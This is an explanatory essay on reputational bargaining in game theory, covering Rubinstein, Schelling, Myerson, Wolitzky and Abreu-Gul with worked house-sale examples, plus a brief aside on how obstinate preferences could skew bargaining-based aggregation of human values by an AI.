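# Reputational bargaining: when a small chance of being obstinate wins a larger share, and what this means for bargaining over an AI's values

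## What is an obstinate bargainer, and why would anyone imitate one?

Reputational bargaining is a part of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It deals with two parties who must agree on how to divide something of value when each suspects that the other may be someone who never gives way. Even a slight suspicion can change who gets what, because it gives flexible people a reason to behave like inflexible ones.

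If a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the owner would accept as little as $15,000, any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. The $5,000 difference is the surplus, the total amount they gain by agreeing. Theorists usually rescale the surplus to 1, so a price of $16,000 gives the buyer a share of 4/5 and the owner 1/5.

Nothing so far determines what price they will settle on. Suppose the buyer is certain that the owner will hold out for $19,000. Then the buyer does best to pay $19,000, and the owner, knowing this, does best to hold out for it. The same reasoning works for $17,000 or $15,001. Game theorists call a pair of plans a Nash equilibrium when each is the best reply to the other, and here there is one for every division of the surplus. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at any price, at least one party would have conceded more rather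 than lose the sale, and the other party knows it. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists for years explained the outcome by a vague notion of "bargaining ability". Even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory, thought that the answer would have to come from the players' psychology.

### Dividing the surplus by patience

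One way out is to account for time, since haggling causes delay and people would rather have their money sooner. Economists model this preference with discounting. If a party discounts the future at rate r, a share x that arrives after t years is worth x·e^(−rt) to that party today. At a rate of 5%, the whole surplus received a year from now is worth 0.951 of what it would be worth today. At 10%, it is worth 0.905. A year's delay therefore hurts the 10% party about twice as much, and the 5% party can exploit that.

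Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, proved that this is enough to fix the division. In the model the parties take turns. One proposes a split, and the other either accepts or waits one period and makes a counterproposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Write δ₁ and δ₂ for the parties' discount factors, which are the values today of a 1 that arrives one period later. Let x be the share party 1 asks for when it is party 1's turn, and y the share party 2 asks for on the other turns. Party 1 should leave party 2 just enough that refusing and waiting a period to get y isn't worth it, and party 2 should do likewise:

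1 − x = δ₂y

1 − y = δ₁x

Solving the pair gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

Suppose party 1 discounts at 5% a year and party 2 at 10%. If they can make only one offer a year, party 1 gets 0.683 of the surplus when proposing first and 0.650 when party 2 proposes first. With monthly offers, the figures are 0.668 and 0.665. As offers become more frequent, the advantage of going first disappears and party 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂), which here is 0.10/0.15, or 2/3. This limit is called the Rubinstein split, in which each party's share is the other party's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Equally patient parties split the surplus in half.

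The two equations show only that these plans fit together. To show that no other plans do, Rubinstein had to exclude threats that a bargainer would not carry out. An owner can announce that $19,000 is the final price, but if the owner would rather take $18,000 than wait another month, the buyer can ignore the announcement. An equilibrium that does not rely on such threats at any point in the game is called subgame-perfect.

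The result is elegant, but Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, report the standard complaint that the predictions depend on details nobody observes, such as whether one side can make offers more often than the other. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, considers a case where party 1 makes two offers in a row for each one from party 2. With frequent offers, the same method gives party 1 a share of 2r₂/(2r₂ + r₁). In the example above, that is 4/5 instead of 2/3, though neither party has become more patient. The units matter too. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have a discount factor above 0.99, then any division can again be an equilibrium.

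This approach is also odd because the outcome depends entirely on the loss from waiting for the next offer, even when offers come so quickly that the loss is tiny. Abreu and Gul (2000) raise this objection in *Bargaining and Reputation*, and admit that much the same applies to their own theory, which replaces a slight impatience with a slight doubt about the opponent's character. They reply that what the opponent does during the bargaining can turn a slight doubt into near-certainty.

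### The power to bind oneself

A quarter of a century before Rubinstein's proof, Schelling had looked for the answer in a bargainer's ability to commit to a price. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will lose $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. If the owner can see the bet and can't get around it, the owner has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. The buyer wins 4/5 of the surplus by giving up the freedom to pay more.

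Schelling found the same tactic in ordinary negotiations. Union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that the officials can't accept less than $2 an hour, even if they want to. A government sends negotiators at a time when the legislature will not meet, with instructions that only the legislature can change. In later work he called bargaining a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions".

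It is a struggle because the owner can commit too, and may already have made a binding promise not to sell below $19,000. If the parties bargain by letter and both sign such promises before the post arrives, there is no sale. The owner can also try to cancel a bet by offering the third party a modest sum to call it off and threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing.

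Binmore and colleagues define a commitment as an action that irrevocably limits a party's later choices, and they share Schelling's doubts about how often people can make one. Because of these doubts, modern bargaining theory tests whether threats are credible. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits Schelling with prompting much of the work on that test. But as late as 1989, hardly anyone had formally modeled bargainers' struggle to commit.

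Fanning and Wolitzky distinguish two kinds of model that have appeared since. In the first, commitment is an explicit move in the game. In a recent example, Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2024), parties can commit themselves because backing down from a demand reduces their payoff. The second kind, reputational models, has no such move. Some bargainers are committed from the start, and the others can pretend to be.

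Schelling had also seen this possibility. In his example, a man knocks at the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot, so a calm and calculating visitor would want bloodshot eyes too. Schelling thought a sophisticated negotiator might find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. In the reputational models, this is fairly easy as long as the other side can't rule out that the obstinacy is real.

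### Adding a small doubt

The formal tool came from a question about business competition. A chain store operates in many towns, and in each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a shop. Fighting a rival with low prices costs the store more than sharing the market. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that if all the players are fully rational and know each other to be rational, the store cannot deter later rivals by fighting the first few, even though that seems a sensible strategy. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to deter, so it will share. A fight in the second-last town could not affect what happens in the last, so the store will share there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if the store had fought every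 rival so far, the next one would still have to expect it to share.

Milgrom and Roberts removed the paradox by adding a little doubt. In their model, the store's rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a simple rule, such as always fighting, whatever the rule costs it. In Kreps and Wilson's companion article, *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), rivals instead think the store might have unusual payoffs that make fighting better for it than sharing. In both models, an ordinary store can gain from fighting, because a fight might persuade later rivals that it is the other kind of store.

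Kreps and Wilson work through a case in which rivals start with a probability of 1/10 that the store is the kind that likes to fight. A rival gains 1/2 by entering if the store shares and loses 1/2 if it fights, so it enters only when it puts the chance of a fight below one half. While five or more towns remain, an ordinary store would be certain to fight, so rivals stay out. With four left, it would fight with a probability of about 0.78, which is still enough to keep the rival out. With three left, it fights with a probability of only 1/3, and the rival enters.

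If 1,000 such stores each face a rival in the third-last town, the 100 that like to fight all do so, and 300 of the 900 ordinary stores fight too. Of the 400 stores that fight, 100 like to, so an onlooker who sees a store fight should raise the probability that it likes to fight from 1/10 to 1/4. If the next rival also enters, the same 100 stores fight again, along with 100 of the 300 imitators. The probability for a store that has fought twice is therefore 100 out of 200, or 1/2.

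This is Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability given new evidence. A party's reputation in a negotiation is the probability that others currently assign to its being obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky write it as z/(1 − F), where z is the probability at the start and F is the probability that the party would have given way by now. In the example, z is 0.1 and F is 0.8 after two fights, so the party's reputation is 0.1/0.2, or one half.

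In the formula, a party that holds out gains reputation only because some ordinary parties would have given up by that point. If everyone always held out, F would be 0 and onlookers would learn nothing from seeing a party hold out. If z is exactly 0, reputation never changes, which is Selten's case.

But z can be very small. Suppose that in Kreps and Wilson's example only one store in 1,000 likes to fight, instead of one in ten. Rivals then enter in the last nine towns instead of the last three. For a chain with a hundred towns, that's not much of a difference.

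### From shops to shares

Abreu and Gul included obstinate types in a model of bargaining over a surplus. An obstinate type always demands a fixed share, accepts any offer at least that large, and refuses anything smaller, however long it has to wait. A rational type maximises its expected discounted payoff, and may do best by copying the obstinate type's demand.

In the house sale, an obstinate buyer might insist on 4/5 of the surplus. A rational buyer can insist on the same 4/5, and the owner can't tell the two apart until the rational buyer gives in. If the owner thinks a rational buyer would probably have raised the offer by now, each further refusal makes it more likely that the buyer is obstinate. Waiting for a better offer then looks less and less worthwhile compared with taking a certain 1/5. The owner can imitate an obstinate bargainer too, and the negotiation then becomes a war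 of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides until one concedes.

The everyday word "stubbornness" covers at least three different things: imitating an obstinate type, being bound to a demand, and having values that make compromise unattractive.

A buyer who imitates an obstinate bargainer would pay $17,000 if nothing less would do, but pretends otherwise. The pretense delays the deal, and an owner patient enough to wait will eventually learn the truth. The buyer with the bet would also be glad to get the house for $17,000 if it weren't for the penalty. Waiting won't help the owner with this buyer, but cancelling the bet will. A third buyer really believes that no house like this is worth more than $16,000, or that paying more would be shameful. Since this buyer isn't pretending and has no contract to cancel, the owner can only change the buyer's mind or offer something else.

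A person who comes to want less from a deal may get better terms without ending up better off. Schelling imagines a buyer who wants a house because it is near his business. If he moved the business, he could truthfully say that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, and he might well get it for that price. But he would be no better off than if he had paid the full $20,000, because he would have less use for the house. Whether such a change is a gain depends on whether you judge the result by the person's old wants or new ones.

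The tough store in Kreps and Wilson's model has unusual preferences, while the one in Milgrom and Roberts's follows a rule. A rival deciding whether to open a shop may not care about this difference, because it only needs to know how likely a fight is. The difference matters more to the stubborn party, who has to live with the outcome, and to anyone designing a procedure that a stubborn bargainer might exploit.

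An AI may use such a procedure. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV, 2004) proposed a goal for a very advanced AI. Roughly, the AI would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it does, and understood and controlled themselves better, to the extent that most of them would then want the same thing. A person's idealized values are what that person would want under those conditions. According to the entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, the AI should mostly leave matters alone where these values conflict, though a few people with strong preferences could counterbalance many with weak ones. Some related proposals would settle conflicts by bargaining, for instance in a simulated parliament. An AI that knew people this well would presumably recognize an imitator. But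 some people's idealized values might really leave no room for compromise, and if the AI has to find a compromise anyway, those people might end up with more than everyone else.

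## How much can one side gain from a small chance of being obstinate?

Suppose that in the house sale the owner is certainly rational, but the buyer has a probability z of being an obstinate type that demands a share a of the surplus, and is otherwise rational. Both parties know all this. Roger Myerson showed in his 1991 textbook *Game Theory* that if the parties take turns making offers quickly enough, a rational buyer gets a share of at least very nearly a. This holds for any z above zero, however small, and whichever party loses more from delay.

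The result can differ greatly from Rubinstein's theory. If the buyer discounts the future at 10% a year and the owner at 5%, patience alone gives the buyer 1/3 of the surplus, for a price of about $18,330. But if one buyer in 1,000 insists on 4/5 of the surplus, a rational buyer can get the price down to nearly $16,000. According to Fanning and Wolitzky, the economist David Kreps conjectured that the result would not depend on who makes offers or when. Abreu and Gul later proved this for any procedure that lets both sides make offers often.

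### Why the owner gives in so soon

The proof first shows that the owner can't hold out forever against a buyer who never budges. Take a = 4/5, so the owner can get 1/5 for certain by conceding, and let both parties discount at 5% a year. Suppose the owner plans to refuse for the next 60 years. The whole surplus, received 60 years from now, is worth only 0.05 today, so the plan makes sense only if the owner sees at least a 0.158 chance that the buyer will give way in the meantime (0.158 × 1 + 0.842 × 0.05 is about 0.2). If the buyer hasn't moved after 60 years, Bayes' rule multiplies the buyer's reputation by at least 1/0.842, or about 1.19. A reputation that starts at 1/1,000 can grow this way only 40 times without exceeding 1. The owner must therefore concede eventually, but this step only establishes that it happens within about 2,500 years.

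The second step brings that date forward. Let T be the latest moment at which the owner might concede to a buyer who is still insisting, and consider the round just before it. Pei writes out the owner's choice for parties with the same discount factor δ per round. Conceding gives the owner 1 − a. Refusing can pay only if the buyer might settle for less than a, and the buyer won't settle for much less, because one more round of insisting will win a, which is worth aδ now. The most the owner can hope for is therefore 1 − aδ. If the buyer settles with probability p, and the owner otherwise concedes a round later, refusing makes sense only when

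p(1 − aδ) + (1 − p)δ(1 − a) ≥ 1 − a

This simplifies to p ≥ 1 − a, which does not depend on δ. With a = 4/5, the owner needs a chance of at least 1/5 that the buyer will settle, whether the rounds are a month or a minute apart. Shorter rounds reduce what the owner loses by refusing once more, but they reduce the possible gain by the same proportion.

When a buyer was expected to settle with probability 1/5 but doesn't, the buyer's reputation rises by a factor of 5/4, or 1/a in general. (Pei's slides give the factor as 1/(1 − a), which looks like a slip.) The same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Starting from 1/1,000, a reputation that grows by a factor of 5/4 each round reaches 1 after 31 rounds, so the owner can refuse only about 31 times. That takes seven months with weekly offers and a little over a day with hourly ones. A rational buyer can copy the obstinate type for that long,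 and so gets 4/5 of the surplus minus the loss from waiting. This comes to 0.777 of the surplus with weekly offers and almost exactly 0.8 with hourly ones.

Counting back round by round is only a heuristic argument. The proof, as Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, instead divides the time before T into intervals, each, say, a tenth as long as the one before. An owner who refuses throughout an interval must believe there is a substantial chance that the buyer will give way before it ends. These chances can't add up to more than the initial probability that the buyer is rational, so the number of such intervals is limited. If T stayed above zero as offers became more frequent, the number of intervals would eventually exceed that limit, so T must shrink to zero.

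The parties' relative patience affects only the number of rounds. If r₁ is the buyer's discount rate and r₂ the owner's, then with short rounds the inequality becomes p ≥ (1 − a)r₂/(a·r₁ + (1 − a)r₂). When the buyer's rate is 10% and the owner's is 5%, p is at least 1/9 instead of 1/5, and the owner can refuse about 59 times instead of 31. With daily offers, this buyer still gets 0.787, whereas patience alone would give 1/3.

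The argument works only if a is less than 1. If the obstinate type wanted the whole surplus, the owner would gain nothing by conceding and so would lose nothing by waiting.

### Which limit comes first

Myerson's theorem fixes the probability z and lets offers become more and more frequent. If you instead fix the time between offers and let z shrink, the number of times the owner can refuse grows without limit, and the share the buyer can secure by insisting shrinks to nothing. At z = 0, the parties return to the Rubinstein split. So for any given z, the theorem's result holds once offers are frequent enough, but no single frequency is enough for every z.

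In practice, the order of limits may matter less than this suggests, because the number of refusals grows only with the logarithm of 1/z. It is 31 when z is one in a thousand and 62 when z is one in a million. With weekly offers and a 5% discount rate for both parties, insisting on 4/5 secures more than the half that an equally patient buyer would get anyway, unless z is below roughly one in 10^47.

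### The link to the Coase conjecture

Fanning and Wolitzky call Myerson's theorem a "reputational Coase conjecture", after an idea that the economist Ronald Coase published in 1972. *Lecture 12* (Wolitzky 2024) explains Coase's idea with his example of the US government selling federal land. As the only seller, the government could start by charging a high monopoly price, but once the keenest buyers have bought, it will want to cut the price to attract the rest. Buyers who foresee the cut will wait for it, so the government competes with its own later prices. Coase conjectured that if the seller can change the price quickly, it will have to start near the price that the least keen buyer is willing to pay.

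In the simplest version, buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the land is worth nothing to the seller. A seller who could commit to a single price would charge 0.5. If the seller can't commit, the first price in the equilibrium Wolitzky derives is √(1 − δ)/(1 + √(1 − δ)), where δ is the discount factor between offers. This price is 0.33 when δ is 0.75, 0.09 when δ is 0.99, and 0.01 when δ is 0.9999.

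The same mathematics applies to a seller who faces one buyer and doesn't know how much that buyer values the good. If offers are frequent, the buyer gets the terms that the seller would give to the least eager type of buyer, whatever the buyer's actual value. Myerson replaced the least eager type with an obstinate one, and a rational buyer then gets the terms that the seller would give to a buyer known to be obstinate.

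Coase's conjecture can fail, but not in a way that affects Myerson's theorem. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, proved that as offers become frequent, equilibria exist in which the seller earns anything from zero to the full monopoly profit. In these equilibria the seller cuts the price very slowly, because a faster cut would lead buyers to expect the price to collapse. Such equilibria can exist when some buyers value the good at barely more than it costs the seller, so that the seller never reaches a final price at which everyone left will buy. If even the least eager buyer would pay clearly more than the cost, there is normally just one equilibrium, and Coase's conjecture holds. Myerson's case is of this second kind, since even the obstinate buyer leaves the owner 1 − a.

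Only part of the Coase conjecture holds when either side may be obstinate and buyers may have outside options. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) shows that as obstinacy becomes very unlikely, the seller's price stays below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest value.

### A guarantee that needs no equilibrium

Myerson's theorem is about equilibrium, so it assumes the owner correctly predicts how a rational buyer will behave. An owner who wrongly expects the buyer to give in soon might refuse for much longer. In *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, Wolitzky (2012) asks how much a buyer can be sure of getting without knowing what the owner expects.

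In this model, the buyer first announces a schedule of what it will demand at each point in time. With probability z, the buyer is then bound to the schedule, and only the buyer knows whether this has happened. The buyer knows only that the owner's plan is a best reply to some belief under which the buyer sticks to the schedule with probability at least z. Wolitzky proves that the largest share the buyer can guarantee is 1/(1 − ln z), where ln is the natural logarithm.

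| Probability of being bound | Share guaranteed by the best schedule | Share guaranteed by the best constant demand | Longest wait at a 5% discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 24 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 34 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 41 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 54 years |

The shares are valued as of the start of bargaining, so they already account for the wait. That wait is the longest the owner could hold out against the best schedule.

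Under that schedule, the demand starts at the guaranteed share and grows with interest at the discount rate until it reaches the whole surplus. With z = 1/10, the buyer would offer about $18,490 for the house today and $18,410 a year from now. Wolitzky notes that American courts often add interest to damages for the time before judgment, and that unions sometimes demand pay for days spent on strike.

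To derive the formula, let the demand at time t be u·e^(rt). The owner refuses for longest if they believe that a buyer who isn't bound will surrender the whole surplus at a random time, and that this is just likely enough to make waiting worthwhile. The owner would accept now if surrender seemed less likely. If it seemed more likely, each day without a surrender would be stronger evidence that the buyer was bound, and the owner would give in sooner.

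Waiting costs the owner r a year, partly in lost interest on the buyer's offer and partly because the offer is getting worse. If the buyer surrendered, the owner would gain the amount the buyer is demanding, u·e^(rt). The expected rate of surrender must therefore be r/(u·e^(rt)), and the chance that the buyer has not surrendered by time T is exp(−(1 − e^(−rT))/u). Once this chance has fallen to z, only a bound buyer can be left. That happens when e^(−rT) = 1 + u·ln z, whereas the demand reaches the whole surplus when e^(−rT) = u. The owner is convinced while there is still something to gain by accepting if 1 + u·ln z is greater than u, which means that u must be less than 1/(1 − ln z).

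If the demand grew more slowly, the owner could accept late and leave the buyer with less than the guarantee. A faster-growing demand could reach the whole surplus before the owner was convinced, and the owner would then have no reason ever to accept. When z is small, the best constant demand, with no interest added, guarantees only about 1/2.72 as much.

### Why the two answers differ

If the obstinate type demands 4/5, Myerson's theorem guarantees a payoff of nearly 0.8 to a buyer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being obstinate, while Wolitzky's guarantees 0.13. Under Wolitzky's weaker assumptions, the same buyer would be guaranteed practically nothing by demanding a constant 4/5, because the owner could hold out for about 550 years.

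The two theorems differ in how much the owner can hope to gain by refusing. In Myerson's equilibrium, the owner knows that a buyer who is about to win 4/5 won't settle for much less. Refusing for another week can therefore gain the owner very little, and is justified only by a 1/5 chance of success. In Wolitzky's worst case, the owner hopes to win everything, so a chance of about 1.25% a year is enough. The buyer's reputation then grows far more slowly.

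The owner's hope may be wrong, but it isn't irrational, because a buyer who expected the owner never to accept anything would have nothing to lose by surrendering. Wolitzky shows that the guarantee stays the same even if both parties are rational, know that they are, know that they know it, and so on. Wolitzky's *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality"* (2012) extends the result to frequent offers at separate moments and, separately, to a stricter test of rationality, which repeatedly rules out plans that would be a mistake at some point in the game. The guarantee doesn't hold under both changes together, since the stricter test is enough to solve Rubinstein's game of separate offers.

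Patience also matters more if we don't assume equilibrium. With z at 1/1,000, a buyer who discounts at half the owner's rate can guarantee itself 0.26, while one who discounts at twice the owner's rate can guarantee itself only 0.06. If the owner might also be bound, the buyer's guarantee falls only in proportion to the probability that the owner is bound.

Wolitzky's figure is only a minimum. Any share from that minimum up to almost the whole surplus is consistent with what the buyer knows about the owner, so Myerson's 0.8 is one of many possible outcomes. That share is more plausible for a union and an employer who have bargained every year for decades than for strangers bargaining once over a house, who have had no chance to learn what the other expects.

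## What happens when both sides might be obstinate?

In Myerson's theorem, the buyer has an unusual advantage because everyone knows that the owner is rational. Usually the owner can also pretend to be obstinate. Each side then hopes the other will give in first, and holding out no longer guarantees anyone a good result. Abreu and Gul worked out who gives in, when, and how much of the surplus the two sides lose by waiting.

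Suppose the buyer insists on paying $17,000 for the house and the owner insists on getting $18,000. Each demands $3,000 of the $5,000 surplus, a share of 0.6, so the demands add up to 1.2 and one side has to give way. The buyer has probability z₁ of being an obstinate type that will never pay more than $17,000, and the owner has probability z₂ of being an obstinate type that will never take less than $18,000. Each is otherwise rational. Both know z₁ and z₂, but each knows only its own type.

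Assume for now that neither side can make a new offer, so a rational party only decides when to concede. The party that concedes gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.6. If nobody ever concedes, both get nothing. In general, write a₁ for the buyer's demand and a₂ for the owner's, with a₁ + a₂ greater than 1. The buyer gets a₁ if the owner concedes and 1 − a₂ if the buyer does. Each side therefore gets a₁ + a₂ − 1 more if the other concedes than if it concedes itself. In this example the difference is 0.2, or the $1,000 between the two prices.

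### How quickly each side gives way

If both parties discount the future at 5% a year, a rational buyer who delays conceding for a year loses 5% of 0.4, or 0.02. If the owner concedes during that year, the buyer gains 0.2. The buyer therefore does better by waiting only if the owner has more than about a one-in-ten chance of conceding within the year.

In equilibrium, the owner's chance of conceding is just high enough to leave the buyer indifferent. If it were any higher, a rational buyer would refuse to concede, and a rational owner would be waiting for nothing. If it were lower, a rational buyer would give up at once, and the owner would have done better to hold out. Write L₂ for the rate at which the owner concedes. The buyer is indifferent when the expected gain from waiting equals the cost:

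L₂(a₁ + a₂ − 1) = r₁(1 − a₂)

L₂ = r₁(1 − a₂)/(a₁ + a₂ − 1)

Swapping the subscripts gives L₁, the buyer's rate. In the example, both rates are 0.05 × 0.4/0.2, or 10% a year. These are averages over rational and obstinate types, because the other side can't tell them apart. Obstinate types never concede, so rational ones have to concede a little faster than 10% a year to keep the average at 10%.

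Oddly, the owner's rate in the formula depends on the buyer's impatience and not on the owner's. An impatient buyer loses more by waiting, and so needs a higher chance of winning to stay in the contest.

Once the contest is under way, both sides must concede at a steady rate rather than on particular dates. Suppose a rational owner were fairly likely to concede at noon on 1 March. No buyer would concede that morning, with such a good chance of winning at noon. But then the owner would gain nothing by waiting until noon and should concede at the start of the morning instead. Abreu and Gul use this kind of reasoning to rule out any sudden burst of concessions after the opening moment. They also rule out pauses, since a party that planned to concede just after a pause would do better to concede at the start of it.

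### Why both reputations reach 1 together

Picture 10,000 owners in this position, of whom 100 are obstinate. If 10% a year of those still holding out concede, about 3,680 are left after ten years, and the 100 obstinate ones make up 2.7% of them. After 30 years about 500 are left, and one in five is obstinate. After 46 years, only the obstinate owners remain. In symbols, the owner's reputation after t years is z₂e^(L₂t), and it reaches 1 at

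T₂ = −ln(z₂)/L₂

(Forty-six years is a long time to argue about a house, but it follows from the 5% discount rate. If waiting cost the parties 5% a week, the contest would last at most 46 weeks, and nothing else would change.)

The buyer's reputation has to reach 1 at the same moment. Suppose the owner's reputation reached 1 first, in year 40, when some rational buyers were still holding out. Those buyers would know the owner was never going to give way, so they would concede at once. But then a rational owner just before that moment would see a good chance of winning within days and stop conceding. The owner's reputation would then stop rising, so it couldn't reach 1 in year 40.

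When the two sides have the same reputation and the same rate, they finish together without any adjustment. Otherwise, the slower side must catch up, which it can do only by conceding with some probability at the very start. Because only rational owners concede, those who remain are more likely to be obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky compare this to a race in which the slower runner gets a head start.

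Only one side can have a chance of conceding in the first instant. If both had one, each would do better to wait an instant and see whether the other concedes.

Suppose the buyer would win the race, so that T₁ is less than T₂. Let F₂(0) be the probability of the owner's initial concession. An owner who doesn't concede then has a reputation of z₂/(1 − F₂(0)), which grows at rate L₂ and has to reach 1 at T₁:

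z₂e^(L₂T₁)/(1 − F₂(0)) = 1

Substituting T₁ = −ln(z₁)/L₁ gives

F₂(0) = 1 − z₂·z₁^(−L₂/L₁)

If the owner concedes at the start, the buyer gets a₁. If not, the buyer is indifferent between waiting and conceding immediately, so the rest of the contest is worth 1 − a₂ to the buyer. A rational buyer therefore expects F₂(0)·a₁ + (1 − F₂(0))(1 − a₂). A rational owner expects only 1 − a₁, because the buyer doesn't concede at the start and the owner can't do better than concede.

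### What a better reputation is worth

If z₁ and z₂ are both 0.01, neither side makes an initial concession. Each rational party expects 0.40, which is what it would get by conceding on the first day. Neither gains from being able to pass for an obstinate type, and together they waste 0.20 of the surplus.

Suppose that two buyers in 100 are obstinate instead of one. The buyer's reputation would reach 1 after 39 years and the owner's after 46, so the owner has to concede at the start with some probability, which the formula puts at 1/2. Of the 10,000 owners, 5,000 concede immediately. The 100 obstinate owners are then 2% of the 5,000 who remain, which matches the buyer's reputation. A rational buyer gets 0.6 half the time and 0.4 the other half, for an average of 0.50. If ten buyers in 100 are obstinate, 9,000 owners concede immediately and a rational buyer gets 0.58 on average.

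| Buyer's initial reputation | Owner's initial reputation | Owner's initial concession | Rational buyer expects | Rational owner expects | Wasted | Longest possible contest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 46 years |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 39 years |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 23 years |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 23 years |
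| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 16 years |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 62 years |

In this example, the division depends only on the ratio of the two reputations. A buyer who is twice as likely as the owner to be obstinate expects 0.50, whether the probabilities are 20% and 10% or 0.2% and 0.1%. If both reputations rise from 1% to 10%, the contest ends sooner but neither side is better off. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses this case of equal patience and equal demands as a benchmark for more complicated negotiations. In this case, the initial concession simplifies to 1 − z₂/z₁.

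The first doubling of the buyer's relative reputation raises the buyer's payoff by 0.10, the second by 0.05 and the third by 0.025. The payoff never exceeds 0.6, which it approaches as the owner's reputation falls towards zero. That limit is Myerson's case of an owner known to be rational.

The owner's column doesn't change. When the buyer moves from an equal reputation to a better one, the buyer's whole gain comes from avoiding delay, so a rational owner loses nothing. But the owner loses when the buyer catches up from behind. Suppose the buyer has a reputation of 0.005 and the owner 0.01, so that the owner expects 0.50 and the buyer 0.40. If the buyer's reputation doubles to 0.01, the buyer still expects 0.40, but the owner's payoff falls to 0.40 because another tenth of the surplus is lost to delay.

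An obstinate party does slightly worse than a rational one that imitates it, because the obstinate party never concedes. A rational buyer can hold out for the full 46 years and then concede if the owner turns out to be obstinate. With both reputations at 0.01, the difference is only 0.0004, because a rational buyer rarely needs to do this, and conceding so late gains little.

### Where the waste comes from

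The waste comes almost entirely from delay. With both reputations at 0.01, both parties are obstinate in one pair in 10,000, and only those pairs never agree. But only half of all pairs settle within the first three and a half years, and about one in seven has still not settled after ten.

Of 10,000 such pairs, 9,801 consist of two rational parties, either of whom would rather pay or accept $17,500 today than fight for years. They still lose about a fifth of the surplus on average, and account for about 97% of the total loss. Each party starts out 99% sure that the other is rational, but that doesn't prevent the loss, because a rational opponent also has a reason to hold out.

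Adding up the two payoffs gives a simple formula for the amount wasted. If the owner is the weaker side, it is

(a₁ + a₂ − 1)(1 − F₂(0))

When neither side makes an initial concession, the parties waste the amount by which their demands exceed the total. If each had demanded 0.51 instead of 0.6, they would have wasted only 0.02 instead of 0.2. This gives a party some reason to make a moderate demand when it has a choice.

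The discount rate doesn't appear in the formula, so making both parties more patient doesn't reduce the waste. If both discounted at 1% a year instead of 5%, each year of delay would waste a fifth as much, but they would also concede a fifth as fast. The contest could then last 230 years, and they would still waste 0.20.

The long delays in these examples depend on nearly equal reputations, so we shouldn't expect them in every negotiation. Still, delay is common in practice. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite data from eBay's Best Offer system, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement. This is one reason they study fixed probabilities of obstinacy as well as vanishingly small ones.

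### Why there is only one equilibrium

Biologists and economists studied wars of attrition long before anyone used them to model bargaining. Wolitzky credits the original version to the biologist John Maynard Smith (1974). In the house sale, the prize is the disputed 0.2, and each party loses 0.02 a year while neither gives in.

Without obstinate types, a war of attrition has many equilibria. The buyer might always concede at the start because the owner never will, or the other way round. Either side might also concede at the start with some probability between zero and one, after which both concede at the usual 10% a year. Any of these can happen, because the parties can keep conceding at that rate forever without anyone's reputation rising above zero. In the house example, a rational buyer could expect a payoff anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

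Even a small chance that each side is obstinate removes this freedom and leaves only one equilibrium. Only rational parties concede, and they do so at a steady rate, so after some time any party still holding out must be obstinate. Both sides have to reach that point at the same moment, and for any given pair of reputations, only one probability of conceding at the start makes that happen. Abreu and Gul note that Kreps and Wilson had already found a unique equilibrium of this kind when they let both players in their entry game have a reputation. The result doesn't need a rule against empty threats, like the one Rubinstein had to add, because the concession game has only one Nash equilibrium to begin with.

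Obstinate types also correct the strange prediction that the more patient side is more likely to give in first. Suppose the buyer discounts at 5% a year and the owner at 10%, with everything else as before. The buyer has to concede at a rate of 20% a year to keep the impatient owner in the contest, while the owner concedes at only 10%. If there are no obstinate types and no initial concession, the buyer gives in first two times out of three. Wolitzky points out the same paradox in the general war of attrition, where the player who values the prize less wins it more often.

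With both initial reputations at 0.01, the buyer's high rate of concession becomes an advantage, because if buyers usually give in quickly, one who hasn't is more likely to be obstinate. The buyer's reputation would reach 1 in 23 years and the owner's in 46, so the owner concedes at the start with probability 0.9. Including later concessions, the owner gives in first about 93% of the time, and a rational buyer expects 0.58. Because the owner is twice as impatient as the buyer, the owner would need an initial reputation of 0.10, ten times the buyer's, to compete on equal terms.

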